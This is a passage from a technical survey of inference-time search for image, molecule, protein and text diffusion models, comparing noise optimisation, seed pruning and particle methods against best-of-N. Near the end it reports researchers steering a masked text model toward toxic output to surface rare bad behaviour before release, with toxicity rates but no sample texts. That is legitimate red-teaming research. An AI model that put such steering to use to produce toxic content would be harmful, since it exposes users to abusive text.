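5. Move the centres to the $k$ best noises found anywhere so far, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

A candidate is thus

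$$z' = c + m \odot \delta$$

where $c$ is the centre, $\delta$ the random shift, $m$ a mask of zeros and ones, and $\odot$ multiplies value by value. When a cube is large, the method also caps the share of values that may change. At a side of 2.0 or more, it changes at most about 20% of them.

The method comes from Bayesian optimisation, a family of techniques for functions that take a lot of time or computation to evaluate. These techniques usually fit a statistical model to predict the scores of untried points. Schweiger and colleagues left the model out because its predictions did not help in such a large and irregular space. Step 5 also differs from the original technique, which keeps its regions separate. In their tests, moving every centre to the best noises overall gave higher scores, because regions that looked promising early often stopped improving.

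Each search used 400 scorer calls per prompt on DrawBench. That takes 20,000 network evaluations on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which uses 50 steps, and 3,200 on SDXL-Lightning, which uses eight. The table gives the average score of the best picture found. CMA-ES is an older general-purpose optimiser that draws candidates from a bell curve, moves the curve's centre towards the best of them and adapts its width in each dimension.

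| Search | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SD 1.5, HPSv2 | SDXL-Lightning, ImageReward | SDXL-Lightning, HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.16 | 0.246 | 0.50 | 0.262 |
| Best-of-400 | 1.44 | 0.302 | 1.54 | 0.324 |
| Zero-order | 1.50 | 0.313 | 1.59 | 0.332 |
| CMA-ES | 1.56 | 0.319 | 1.67 | 0.344 |
| Trust-region, fixed cube size | 1.60 | 0.318 | 1.64 | 0.333 |
| Trust-region | 1.62 | 0.322 | 1.66 | 0.340 |

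Trust-region search scores highest on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but CMA-ES is slightly ahead on SDXL-Lightning with both scorers. Best-of-400 achieves 90% of trust-region search's improvement in ImageReward on either model, and roughly three-quarters of its improvement in HPSv2. In each column, the same scorer guided the search and graded the result, so the numbers measure how well each method raises that scorer's score and can't establish that the pictures are better.

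The molecule experiments used EquiFM, a flow model whose source noise has only 291 numbers. The task was to match randomly chosen target values for several chemical properties, as estimated by trained prediction networks. With three properties, the average error was 1.21 without search, 0.47 with best-of-N, 0.43 with zero-order search and 0.39 with trust-region search. With six properties, trust-region search cut the error from 1.15 to 0.55, compared with 0.62 for best-of-N. CMA-ES did no better than best-of-N on three properties and barely better on six. Schweiger and colleagues also measured the share of molecules that were chemically stable, which none of the searches optimized. It was 88.3% without search, 84.2% with best-of-N and 85.7% with trust-region search. With a gradient-based method, only 68.0% were stable, and the molecules matched the targets less closely than with best-of-N.

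For proteins, each search was limited to 64,000 network evaluations. The generator, Proteina, takes 400 steps per structure, so each search could score only 160 structures. The scorer tests whether a generated protein backbone is designable, meaning that some sequence of amino acids would fold into it. One network proposes a sequence, another predicts how that sequence folds, and the score is $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the deviation in ångströms between the predicted shape and the generated one. For backbones of 50 amino acids, the average score rose from 0.05 without search to 0.53 with best-of-N, 0.62 with CMA-ES and 0.65 with trust-region search. For 100 amino acids, the averages were 0.02, 0.33, 0.44 and 0.45, in the same order. The shorter proteins also became more alike, as the number of distinct structural groups per designable protein fell from 0.71 to 0.30 with trust-region search and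 to 0.27 with best-of-N.

All of these experiments used deterministic samplers. With a stochastic sampler, the image changes even when the starting noise barely does, which makes searching in small steps less effective. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, switching to a stochastic sampler lowered the ImageReward score of trust-region search from 1.62 to 1.52, while the best-of-N score stayed about the same, going from 1.43 to 1.45.

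### Estimating a direction from scores

Zero-order search keeps the best variant in each round and discards the other scores, which can also be used to estimate the direction in which $R$ rises. Tang and colleagues explored this in 2024 with Direct Noise Optimization, which normally backpropagates the scorer's gradient to the noise. For scorers without gradients, they tried three substitutes. One treats the generator and scorer as a single black box and estimates their combined gradient from changes in the score. The other two estimate only the scorer's gradient and calculate the generator's exactly. The fastest of the three perturbs the source noise, generates new pictures and relates the differences between pictures to the differences in score. It works with a closed scorer, but it differentiates through the generator, so it needs full access to that network and a lot of memory.

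Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models*, avoid differentiation altogether. Their method, ZeNO, works as follows:

1. Start from a random noise $z$.
2. Draw N perturbations $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_N$ and make N variants $\sqrt{1-\beta}\,z + \sqrt{\beta}\,\epsilon_n$, with $\beta = 0.01$.
3. Generate an output from each variant and score it, giving $r_1, \dots, r_N$ with average $\bar r$.
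4. Weight each perturbation by how far its score lies above or below the average: $u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n (r_n - \bar r)\,\epsilon_n$.
5. Replace $z$ with $\sqrt{1-\beta}\,z + \sqrt{\beta}\,\epsilon + \eta u$, where $\epsilon$ is a fresh draw and $\eta = 1.5$. Rescale the result to length $\sqrt{d}$ and return to step 2.

Suppose two variants score 6 and 4. The average is 5, so $u = (\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2)/2$, and the noise moves towards the better variant and away from the worse one. If both score 5, $u$ is zero and the noise only drifts at random. ZeNO therefore suits scorers that return finely graded numbers, and would work poorly with a judge whose ratings often tie.

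The estimate is also very rough. With 16 variants and a noise of 16,384 numbers, the cosine of the angle between $u$ and the true gradient is typically about $\sqrt{16/16384}$, or 1/32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of each step goes in irrelevant directions, so the method needs many rounds. Kim and colleagues used 200 rounds, or 3,200 generated pictures per search, with generators that need only one network evaluation per picture.

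Their strongest evidence comes from GenEval's counting prompts, with GenEval's object detector as the scorer. On DMD2, a one-step generator derived from Stable Diffusion XL, 16.3% of pictures passed without search, 83.8% with best-of-N at the same number of generator calls, and 95.0% with ZeNO. On prompts about position, however, best-of-N did better than ZeNO, with 84.0% against 76.0% on DMD2 and 90.0% against 68.0% on SDXL-Turbo, another one-step generator. Kim and colleagues attribute this to ZeNO's dependence on its starting noise, since small steps seldom move an object to the other side of a picture. The same detector guided the search and graded the results, so all of these percentages are inflated.

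Some of their other comparisons are hard to trust. On SDXL-Turbo with a scorer for visual appeal, a single unsearched picture averages 5.43 and best-of-N averages 4.65. Choosing the highest-scoring picture can't lower the average score, so the two figures must come from different conditions or contain an error. ZeNO scores 6.00 in the same comparison, but this falls to 4.59 when the step size $\beta$ rises from 0.01 to 0.05, so the step size must be chosen carefully.

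Chang and Ye (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment*, study why direction estimates fail. When they replaced the true gradient with an estimate in a search guided by PickScore, the noise drifted away from its normal length and the picture collapsed. Their method, ZeNOVA, handles length and direction separately, with small steps for the length. It begins with wide perturbations, which can find differences in score where narrow ones find only ties, and narrows them over time. It also occasionally proposes an entirely fresh noise $z'$ and accepts it with probability

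$$\min\left\{1,\; \exp\!\left(\frac{R(z')-R(z)}{\lambda}\right)\right\}$$

The search always accepts a better noise and sometimes accepts a slightly worse one. On its own, this rule would eventually sample from the tilted distribution, but Chang and Ye point out that with a limited number of tries it does worse than keeping the best noise. Combined with small steps, it lets the search escape a poor start, which addresses the weakness that Kim and colleagues identified in ZeNO. Chang and Ye report higher scores than every other gradient-free method they tested.

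### Starting more candidates and dropping some early

Every search so far generates a finished picture before it scores a noise. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (Guimarães and Perona, 2026) saves compute by abandoning weak candidates early, where a "seed" is the source noise. At the paper's standard budget, the procedure is the same pruning that Fan and colleagues combined with Keystone, but with slightly later cuts. Of eight candidates, four continue after a quarter of the steps and two after half. With 64 steps, this takes $8\times16 + 4\times16 + 2\times32 = 256$ network evaluations, the same number as best-of-4. Unlike best-of-N, the method needs a generator that lets the user read previews and stop a run.

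Its success depends on whether the early previews identify the right candidates. With ImageReward as the scorer, the noise that would have given the best finished picture survived the cut from eight to four about 80% of the time, and the cut from four to two about 90% of the time. When a cut removed the best candidate, the survivors usually included one that scored almost as well.

Guimarães and Perona compared the method with best-of-4 and six more elaborate searches that copy, branch or redraw samples during denoising. All used the same amount of compute, with ImageReward as the scorer. The table shows the share of GenEval prompts each method got right according to the benchmark's detector, which the searches did not use. The last column gives the ImageReward score on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL).

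| Method | SD 1.5 | SDXL | SD 3.5 | ImageReward, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | 0.434 | 0.529 | 0.713 | 0.431 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.542 | 0.629 | 0.747 | 1.098 |
| Progressive seed pruning | 0.574 | 0.645 | 0.747 | 1.224 |
| Breadth-first search | 0.564 | 0.636 | 0.747 | 1.247 |
| FK steering | 0.531 | 0.627 | 0.742 | 1.189 |
| Rollover budget forcing | 0.520 | 0.618 | 0.738 | 1.133 |
| DSearch | 0.506 | 0.589 | 0.704 | 1.186 |
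| SVDD | 0.489 | 0.556 | 0.719 | 0.682 |
| Noise trajectory search | 0.478 | 0.580 | 0.699 | 0.967 |

Five of the six elaborate methods produced fewer correct pictures than best-of-4 on all three models. The sixth, breadth-first search, beat best-of-4 on two models and tied with it on Stable Diffusion 3.5. On SDXL, three of the five weaker methods still ranked above best-of-4 on ImageReward, the scorer that guided the search.

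Human judges ranked the methods similarly. Three paid annotators judged whether each picture matched its prompt, with 553 pictures for each of five methods on each model. On SDXL, the majority accepted 71.3% of the pictures from pruning, 68.2% from best-of-4, 67.6% from FK steering and 64.9% from DSearch. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, pruning led best-of-4 by only one percentage point, or about six pictures, too few to mean much.

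The comparison covers one small budget, and the rival methods' results depend on how well Guimarães and Perona configured them. Several of those methods need a stochastic sampler, which worked badly with Stable Diffusion 3.5. GenEval also favours early pruning, because denoising settles the number and position of objects early. Guimarães and Perona expect smaller gains for qualities that emerge late, such as fine detail.

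The same idea works on prompts. ChatGPT wrote 24 versions of each GenEval prompt, and the source noise stayed fixed. On SDXL, GenEval accuracy was 0.501 for a single version, 0.598 for the best of four and 0.604 with pruning.

### A small model with search against a large one without

A small model might replace a bigger one if search improves it enough. Ma and colleagues tested this with PixArt-Σ, which is much smaller than FLUX. Best-of-N selected pictures by their average rank on three scorers: a predictor of visual appeal, CLIPScore (the CLIP network's measure of how well picture and text match) and ImageReward. Compute is shown relative to generating one FLUX picture. The last column is the average of Gemini's five ratings out of 100. The search did not use these ratings.

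| Model | Compute | Visual appeal | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, no search | 1 | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| PixArt-Σ, no search | 0.06 | 5.94 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 84.67 |
| PixArt-Σ, short search | 0.09 | 6.03 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 85.62 |
| PixArt-Σ, long search | 2.59 | 6.20 | 0.73 | 1.15 | 86.95 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that PixArt-Σ outperforms FLUX with a tenth of the compute. Their compute figure for PixArt-Σ, 0.09, may be too low, because the Gemini score reported with it is identical to the one they list elsewhere for a search of four iterations. If each iteration generates one picture at 0.06, the total compute would be about 0.24, still far below FLUX's.

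A bigger problem is that the search selected for the first three metrics directly, and PixArt-Σ already led on Gemini's average before any search because of its scores for originality and emotional resonance. That average hides a weakness in accuracy to the prompt, where FLUX scored 89.35 and PixArt-Σ 84.60. Four search iterations raised PixArt-Σ to 87.88, and 64 raised it to 89.30, only about level with FLUX without search. Search can make up for a smaller model, but for following the prompt it took far more than a tenth of the compute.

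The model also cannot be too small. On ImageNet, Ma and colleagues found that a mid-sized model with search beat a larger one without it at low compute budgets, but the smallest model in the same family was too weak to catch up even with search.

### What one search costs

A search that scores only finished outputs needs K × S network evaluations and K scorer calls for K candidates and S denoising steps. Pruning needs fewer network evaluations per candidate but more scorer calls (14, compared with four for best-of-4), because it scores survivors again. With a light scorer such as ImageReward, the extra calls add little time. Guimarães and Perona measured 13.7 seconds per SDXL picture with pruning, 12.5 with best-of-4 and 23.9 with best-of-8.

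When the judge is a language model, the number of rounds also matters, because each round cannot start until the previous one has been scored. The table applies the price and delay per call of Jev, Keystone's judge, to the searches in this section, assuming that all calls within a round run at once.

| Search | Network evaluations | Judge calls | Rounds | Judge cost | Time waiting for judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
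| Best-of-4, SDXL | 256 | 4 | 1 | $0.0003 | 8 seconds |
| Progressive seed pruning, SDXL | 256 | 14 | 3 | $0.0009 | 25 seconds |
| Best-of-96, FLUX | 2,880 | 96 | 1 | $0.006 | 8 seconds |
| Zero-order search, FLUX | 2,880 | 96 | 48 | $0.006 | 7 minutes |
| Trust-region search, SD 1.5 | 20,000 | 400 | 20 | $0.026 | 3 minutes |
| ZeNO, one-step generator | 3,200 | 3,200 | 200 | $0.21 | 28 minutes |

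GPT-5.4 costs 22 times as much per call, so using it as the judge would cost 57 cents for one trust-region search and $4.58 for one ZeNO search. Best-of-N and zero-order search cost the same on FLUX, but best-of-N waits for the judge once and zero-order search 48 times.

Comparing searches by their number of network evaluations can be misleading when they use different generators. ZeNO uses fewer evaluations than trust-region search only because its generators need one step per picture. With a 50-step generator, its 3,200 pictures would take 160,000 evaluations. One search by Schweiger and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.5 made 400 pictures and took 227 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, so 3,200 would take about half an hour at the same speed. At two seconds per picture, a person could score 400 in 13 minutes but would need an hour and three-quarters for 3,200.

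## Steering during denoising

A stochastic sampler adds random noise at every denoising step, so a search can choose among candidates for that noise as well as for the starting noise. Each choice depends on an estimate of how the unfinished output will turn out, and these estimates are least reliable early in denoising.

### Mixing several noises into one

Sampling Demons, the method with which Yeh and colleagues tested Gemini and GPT-4 Turbo as judges, builds the noise for each step out of several candidates. One step works as follows:

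1. Draw K noise arrays $z_1, \dots, z_K$.
2. Take a trial step with each, then run a deterministic sampler from there to get a clean preview.
3. Score the previews, giving $R_1, \dots, R_K$.
4. Turn the scores into weights $b_1, \dots, b_K$ and add up the weighted arrays.
5. Rescale the sum to the normal length $\sqrt{d}$ and take the real step with it.

In symbols, the noise for the real step is

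$$z^* = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sum_k b_k z_k}{\left\lVert \sum_k b_k z_k \right\rVert}$$

There are two rules for the weights. The tanh rule compares each score with the average $\bar R$, and the softmax rule gives every noise a positive share:

$$b_k = \tanh\!\left(\frac{R_k - \bar R}{\tau}\right) \qquad\text{or}\qquad b_k = \frac{\exp(R_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(R_j/\tau)}$$

Suppose four noises lead to previews that score 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. The softmax rule with $\tau = 0.5$ gives them weights of 0.12, 0.22, 0.48 and 0.18. The tanh rule, with $\tau$ equal to the standard deviation of the scores as Yeh and colleagues recommend, gives −0.83, 0, 0.92 and −0.37. A negative weight flips the sign of its noise array, so the method moves away from the poor noises as well as towards the good one. ZeNO estimates a direction for the source noise in much the same way.

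Rescaling is necessary because independent arrays with thousands of values are almost perpendicular, so a weighted sum rarely has the right length. Without rescaling, the softmax mixture in this example would be about 43% too short and the tanh mixture about 29% too long.

Yeh and colleagues compared the rules using a network that predicts how people rate a picture's visual appeal. The tanh rule reached an average of 7.45. The softmax rule reached 7.28 at $\tau = 0.01$, where it does little more than pick the best noise, and 6.30 at $\tau = 1$. The same network guided the search and scored the results, so these figures measure how well each rule raises the network's score.

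The previews take most of the time. By default each one needs 20 further solver steps, and a run that tries 16 noises at each of 64 steps needs 1,024 previews. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, such a run took 19 minutes per picture and gave an average score of 7.39. The paper's introduction highlights average scores above 8, but these took 79 minutes per picture on that model and 189 minutes on Stable Diffusion XL. Best-of-N levelled off at about 6.5 after 800 scorer calls, which took more than ten minutes.

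Shorter previews may be a better use of the time. Yeh and colleagues compared each preview's score with the average score of the pictures the stochastic sampler would go on to produce. Early in denoising, the error had a standard deviation of 0.40 points for 20-step previews and 0.42 for four-step previews, which took a fifth of the time. The standard deviation was 0.49 for one-step previews from a consistency model, a network trained to jump straight from noise to a clean picture. With five minutes per picture, one-step previews gave an average score of 7.27 and 20-step previews 6.72, because the faster previews left time for four times as many denoising steps.

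Yeh and colleagues also prove that the tanh rule improves the final score if a preview's score equals the average score of its possible continuations. This assumption is least reliable where the scorer has a narrow peak. A preview on the peak scores very well, but the finished pictures scatter around the peak and score lower.

### The value of a half-finished sample

The ideal estimate for an unfinished sample takes into account everything it might turn into. The value function does this:

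$$V(x_t) = \lambda \log \mathbb{E}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_0)}{\lambda}\right)\,\middle|\;x_t\right]$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over all the outputs that the unsteered model could produce from $x_t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering, as in the tilted distribution. Suppose a half-finished picture has a 90% chance of ending with a score of 5 and a 10% chance of ending with an 8. Its average score is 5.3, but its value is 6.1 at $\lambda = 1$ and 7.4 at $\lambda = 0.25$. A smaller $\lambda$ steers more strongly because it gives more weight to a small chance of a high score.

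This definition is useful because exact values would make exact sampling possible. At each step, the sampler would choose the next state with probability

$$p^*(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) \propto p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{V(x_{t-1})}{\lambda}\right)$$

and the finished outputs would follow the tilted distribution, with no need to generate extra candidates and discard them.

*Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-based Decoding* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a practical method called SVDD. At each step, SVDD draws several possible next states from the unsteered model, estimates the value of each and keeps one. Because it needs only value estimates and samples from the model, it also works on discrete data. Li and colleagues applied it to images, molecules, DNA and RNA.

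The estimate comes either from a network trained to predict final scores or from scoring the preview, which is simpler but can mislead. If half the continuations put a cat on the left of the picture and half put it on the right, the preview is a blur of both, and it may score lower than any finished picture.

SVDD can choose the survivor at random, with higher-valued candidates more likely to be chosen, or always take the highest. Singhal and colleagues note that the second version amounts to best-of-N at every step. Either way, all the candidates at the next step come from one survivor, so the method can't go back to a candidate it dropped too early. This may be why SVDD produced fewer correct pictures than best-of-4 in the comparison by Guimarães and Perona.

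### Searching longer at each step

Sampling Demons and SVDD draw one batch of candidates per denoising step. In *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, Ramesh and Mardani (2025) instead run a small search at every step. Their epsilon-greedy method starts from a random noise sample and makes four candidates. Each candidate is a fresh random sample with probability 0.4 and otherwise a slightly altered copy of the current one. The method scores a one-step preview from each candidate, moves to the best one and repeats this 20 times before taking the denoising step.

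Fresh draws won almost every round in the earliest steps. In the middle of denoising, they won mainly in the first few rounds, and small changes did better after that. Ramesh and Mardani suggest that small changes matter most in the middle steps, where the picture's main features take shape and the score is most sensitive to them. But the search doesn't rescale the noise, so if all 20 moves were small changes in unrelated directions, the array would end up about 14% too long, enough to leave the range the generator was trained on.

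On small ImageNet pictures, epsilon-greedy search raised a classifier's average probability for the requested category to 0.99, from 0.38 without search. Best-of-4 reached 0.55, and zero-order search at every step, which never takes fresh draws after its start, reached 0.63. Epsilon-greedy search also beat a tree search that used 2.7 times as many network evaluations. But it used 1,440 evaluations per picture, compared with 72 for best-of-4. The results also come from only 36 pictures per method, and the classifier used to measure them was also the scorer that guided the search. When Guimarães and Perona gave epsilon-greedy search and best-of-4 equal compute and graded with an object detector, best-of-4 did better.

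Search over Paths, by Ma and colleagues, denoises several candidates part of the way, adds fresh noise to make several versions of each, and denoises all of these to a slightly cleaner level than before. It then scores the previews, keeps the best candidates and repeats. Since the method adds the randomness itself, it works even with a deterministic sampler.

### Feynman–Kac steering

The methods in the next group carry several unfinished samples, or particles, through denoising together and move compute from weak ones to strong ones. Statisticians know this technique as sequential Monte Carlo or particle filtering. The version by Singhal and colleagues, Feynman–Kac steering, takes its name from a branch of mathematics that deals with weighted random paths. It works as follows:

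1. Start k particles from independent source noises.
2. Run each one with the ordinary stochastic sampler up to a checkpoint.
3. Form a preview of each particle and score it.
4. Convert the scores into weights.
5. Draw k new particles from the old ones, with replacement, in proportion to the weights. Strong particles usually get several copies and weak ones often disappear.
6. Return to step 2 until denoising is complete.

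Copies of the same particle diverge again because each receives its own noise in later steps. With a deterministic sampler they would stay identical.

Take four particles whose previews score 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, and use weights of $\exp(2r)$, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Particle | Score | Weight | Share | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
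| C | 0.9 | 6.05 | 0.48 | 1.94 |
| D | 0.4 | 2.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

C gets about two copies on average, but the draw is random. There is a 7% chance that C gets none, and a 40% chance that A, the weakest, survives. The effective sample size summarises how evenly the weights are spread:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the share of particle $i$. It ranges from 1, when one particle has all the weight, to k, when all have the same. Here it is 3.05. A common rule is to resample only when this number falls below half the number of particles, and otherwise to carry the weights forward to the next checkpoint. Singhal and colleagues usually steer much harder, with $\lambda = 0.1$ (their notation has the reciprocal, 10). At that setting C would get 97% of the weight and the effective sample size would be 1.05.

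The example is a first checkpoint; at later ones, the weights must not count the same reward twice. One solution is to reward only the improvement since the last checkpoint, with a weight of $\exp((r_{\text{now}} - r_{\text{before}})/\lambda)$. When these weights are multiplied over the whole run, the intermediate scores cancel and leave $\exp(r(x_0)/\lambda)$, the factor that the tilted distribution requires. But if one particle stays at 2, the top of ImageReward's range according to Singhal and colleagues, while another rises from 0 to 1, the second gets 7.4 times the weight of the first at $\lambda = 0.5$, although it is worse. This is harmless with many particles, since the first particle got extra copies earlier, but with four it can eliminate the best picture.

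Singhal and colleagues therefore prefer to weight each particle by its highest score so far, with a correction at the end. On Stable Diffusion XL with four particles, this raised the average GenEval accuracy from 0.603 to 0.633. They then return the particle with the highest score, so in practice the procedure maximises the score, even though its theory concerns sampling.

### How particles become copies of one ancestor

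Resampling often ends a line of descent and never creates a new one. In the example, the first resampling might keep two copies of C, one of B and one of D. The second might keep three descendants of C and one of B, and after the third, all four particles could descend from C.

Resampling can leave particles with the same source noise even when their scores are equal. The chance that two new particles copy the same parent is the sum of the squared normalized weights, which is 1 divided by the effective sample size. For four equally weighted particles, it is 25%. After five such resamplings, two particles have a 76% chance of tracing back to the same source noise. If the effective sample size is 3.05 each time, the chance is 86%. The later the copying happens, the more the finished pictures have in common, because the remaining noise can change only details.

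Singhal and colleagues measured the effect on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four particles and 100 denoising steps. Diversity in the table is the average squared distance between the pictures in CLIP's internal representation. The scores come from ImageReward, which also guided the search.

| Setting | Average score | Best of the four | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent pictures | 0.234 | 0.800 | 0.348 |
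| λ = 1, resampling every 20 steps | 0.502 | 0.763 | 0.173 |
| λ = 0.1, resampling every 20 steps | 0.811 | 0.927 | 0.091 |
| λ = 0.1, mostly in the first 30 steps | 0.506 | 0.783 | 0.193 |

Mild steering raises the average score but lowers the best score, because four similar pictures offer less to choose from than four independent ones. Strong steering produces a higher-scoring best picture than best-of-4, but its four pictures look much alike. Resampling mostly in the first 30 steps also does worse than best-of-4, probably because the previews are still too blurry for ImageReward to rank them well.

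### Does it beat best-of-N on images?

In the original experiments, Feynman–Kac steering with four particles beat best-of-4 on GenEval for all four image models, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. Later comparisons by other groups found the opposite. The results below all use Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward as the scorer.

| Comparison by | Pictures or particles | Best-of-N, GenEval | Feynman–Kac, GenEval |
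|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | 4 | 0.524 | 0.546 |
| Guimarães and Perona | 4 | 0.542 | 0.531 |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 | 0.599 | 0.553 |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 | 0.670 | 0.630 |

The last two rows come from *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In their tests, best-of-N also had the higher ImageReward score, even though ImageReward guided the particles. The set-ups differ, and best-of-4 alone varies by more than seven points between groups. Still, two of the three groups found that copying promising particles worked less well than generating independent images, so Feynman–Kac steering has no dependable advantage on images at this scale.

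Singhal and colleagues also report that steering makes Stable Diffusion 2.1 both more accurate and faster than Stable Diffusion XL, a model three times its size. The steered model scored 0.629 for accuracy, against 0.557 for the larger model. It took 9.1 seconds, against 11.5, but this doesn't show that it is faster, because it ran on two graphics cards. On one card it took 17.4 seconds. Best-of-4 with the smaller model achieved most of the accuracy gain, reaching 0.617 in 15.6 seconds.

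### Training the sampler to propose better candidates

Feynman–Kac steering uses the scores only after the particles have moved. If the unsteered model rarely goes anywhere good, most particles waste their steps and resampling can only pick the least bad. Wang and colleagues add a small network, called a twisting function, that changes the proposals themselves. For text, it raises or lowers the probabilities of particular tokens. The main model stays fixed, and training goes in rounds:

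1. Run the particles with the current twisting function.
2. Weight each complete run by how much more often it should occur under the tilted distribution than it does now.
3. Raise these weights to a power between 0 and 1, which makes them more even.
4. Train the twisting function to make the heavily weighted runs more likely, then return to step 1.

Step 3 is the trust region in the method's name. With few particles, one lucky run can have nearly all the weight, and the network would learn to imitate only that run. In the four-particle example, raising the weights to a power of 0.5 would change the shares from 0.12, 0.22, 0.48 and 0.18 to 0.18, 0.24, 0.36 and 0.22. The method sets the power so that the new distribution stays within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the current one. With a perfect twisting function, $\exp(V/\lambda)$, where $V$ is the value function, all the runs would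 have equal weight and there would be no reason to drop any.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, two rounds of four particles reached an ImageReward score of 0.979, compared with 0.945 for best-of-8, which also generated eight pictures. However, best-of-8 scored higher on both measures that did not guide the search, with GenEval accuracy of 0.670 against 0.601 and a score of 0.276 against 0.270 on HPS, a second reward model. The method also requires a training run for each scorer, which makes it less convenient than black-box steering that needs no training.

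### Particles for text

Particle methods also work on masked text models, with one change to the preview. A half-finished text contains masks, and an average of several texts is not a text. Singhal and colleagues therefore fill the masks with random draws from the network's current predictions, score several completions and average the scores. The draws need no extra runs of the text generator, but each completion requires a scorer call.

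The experiments used MDLM, a masked model with 170 million parameters, to write 20 continuations for each of 15 opening phrases. Two of the three scorers measured perplexity, which is low when a language model gives the text high probability. One used the language model GPT-2 and the other a simple table of three-word sequences. The third scorer was a classifier of grammatical acceptability trained on CoLA, a collection of sentences that linguists have marked as acceptable or not. The results table gives perplexity under GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and the percentage of texts that the CoLA classifier accepted.

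| Search | Scorer | Perplexity (lower is better) | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 79.2 | 30.0% |
| Feynman–Kac, 4 particles | GPT-2 | 51.5 | 43.0% |
| Best-of-4 | GPT-2 | 57.1 | 38.0% |
| Best-of-8 | GPT-2 | 46.2 | 37.7% |
| Feynman–Kac, 4 particles | Three-word sequences | 37.2 | 35.3% |
| Best-of-8 | Three-word sequences | 44.7 | 35.0% |
| Feynman–Kac, 4 particles | CoLA classifier | 69.6 | 68.3% |
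| Best-of-4 | CoLA classifier | 68.6 | 61.0% |
| Best-of-8 | CoLA classifier | 64.6 | 73.3% |

With equal numbers of texts, the particles beat best-of-N on the measure they target, but best-of-8 overtakes four particles in two of the three cases. The classifier that guided the search in the CoLA rows also measured acceptability, and GPT-2 XL is closely related to GPT-2, so neither is an independent check. The rows for three-word sequences are more informative. That scorer halved the perplexity but made only 5% more of the texts acceptable to the classifier, so predictable word sequences did not mean grammatical sentences.

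Wang and colleagues tested their trained version on the same model, using GPT-2 perplexity for both steering and evaluation. Perplexity fell to 29.8, compared with 36.7 for Feynman–Kac steering and 44.1 for best-of-N, each with 48 texts in total. Their CoLA score rose to 0.727, compared with 0.393 for Feynman–Kac steering, but they had included CoLA in their scorer and left it out of the one used for Feynman–Kac steering. Their texts also had less varied vocabulary than those from either of the other methods.

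Toxicity provides a better test, because Singhal and colleagues checked the results with a second classifier that the search did not use. They steered towards toxic text as a way to find rare bad behaviour before a model is released. Each row covers 300 texts from MDLM.

| Search | Toxic according to the scorer | Toxic according to the held-out classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Best-of-8 | 3.7% | 10.3% |
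| 4 particles, 4 completions per preview | 22.0% | 28.3% |
| 4 particles, 16 completions | 47.0% | 47.7% |
| 8 particles, 4 completions | 52.3% | 43.3% |
| 8 particles, 16 completions | 69.7% | 57.3% |

Here steering has a large advantage over best-of-N. Toxic outputs are so rare that eight independent texts seldom include one, whereas steering can move the particles slightly towards toxicity at each of 50 checkpoints. Measured by the held-out classifier, most of the effect is real. With weak search, the held-out classifier flags more texts than the scorer does, but with the strongest search it flags 12 percentage points fewer. Some of the gains from stronger search therefore come from texts that only the scorer flags.

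The search also makes far more scorer calls than best-of-8, which needs eight per text. Eight particles with four completions each at 50 checkpoints need 1,600 calls, and with 16 completions each they need 6,400. That many calls are affordable with a small classifier but not with a commercial language model as judge.

### Repeating the search with particle Gibbs

A particle method makes one pass from noise to output, and anything it drops on the way is gone. Dang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement*, add further passes, using an older statistical method called particle Gibbs:

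1. Generate one text and store every intermediate state. This is the reference.
2. Start k − 1 new particles from a fully masked text and run them alongside the reference.
3. At each checkpoint, weight all k, including the reference, and draw k − 1 new particles from them. The reference itself continues unchanged.
4. At the end, choose one of the k finished texts at random, in proportion to the weights. Its full history becomes the new reference. Return to step 2.

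New particles can branch off from the reference at any checkpoint, so the next pass can build on a good text from the previous one. Since the reference always survives to the end of a pass, unlucky resampling can't remove it.

The main test used LLaDA, a masked model with 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. The scorer was a reward model trained to rate the steps of a solution. It can score partial solutions directly, so previews were unnecessary. This is one of the cleanest tests of steering because final answers were checked against the correct ones, so a wrong answer counted as wrong even if the solution scored highly.

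With 16 particles in total, ordinary particle steering solved 92.3% of the problems and two passes of eight particles each solved 93.3%. Across budgets, repeated passes added 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points. An adaptive version, which generates one solution and runs further passes only if its score is below a threshold, gained more. It solved 90.1% of the problems with an average of 2.9 particles, compared with 88.6% for ordinary steering with four, and it reached 94.5% with an average of 24.8. Much of this extra gain probably comes from stopping early on easy problems, which best-of-N could also do.

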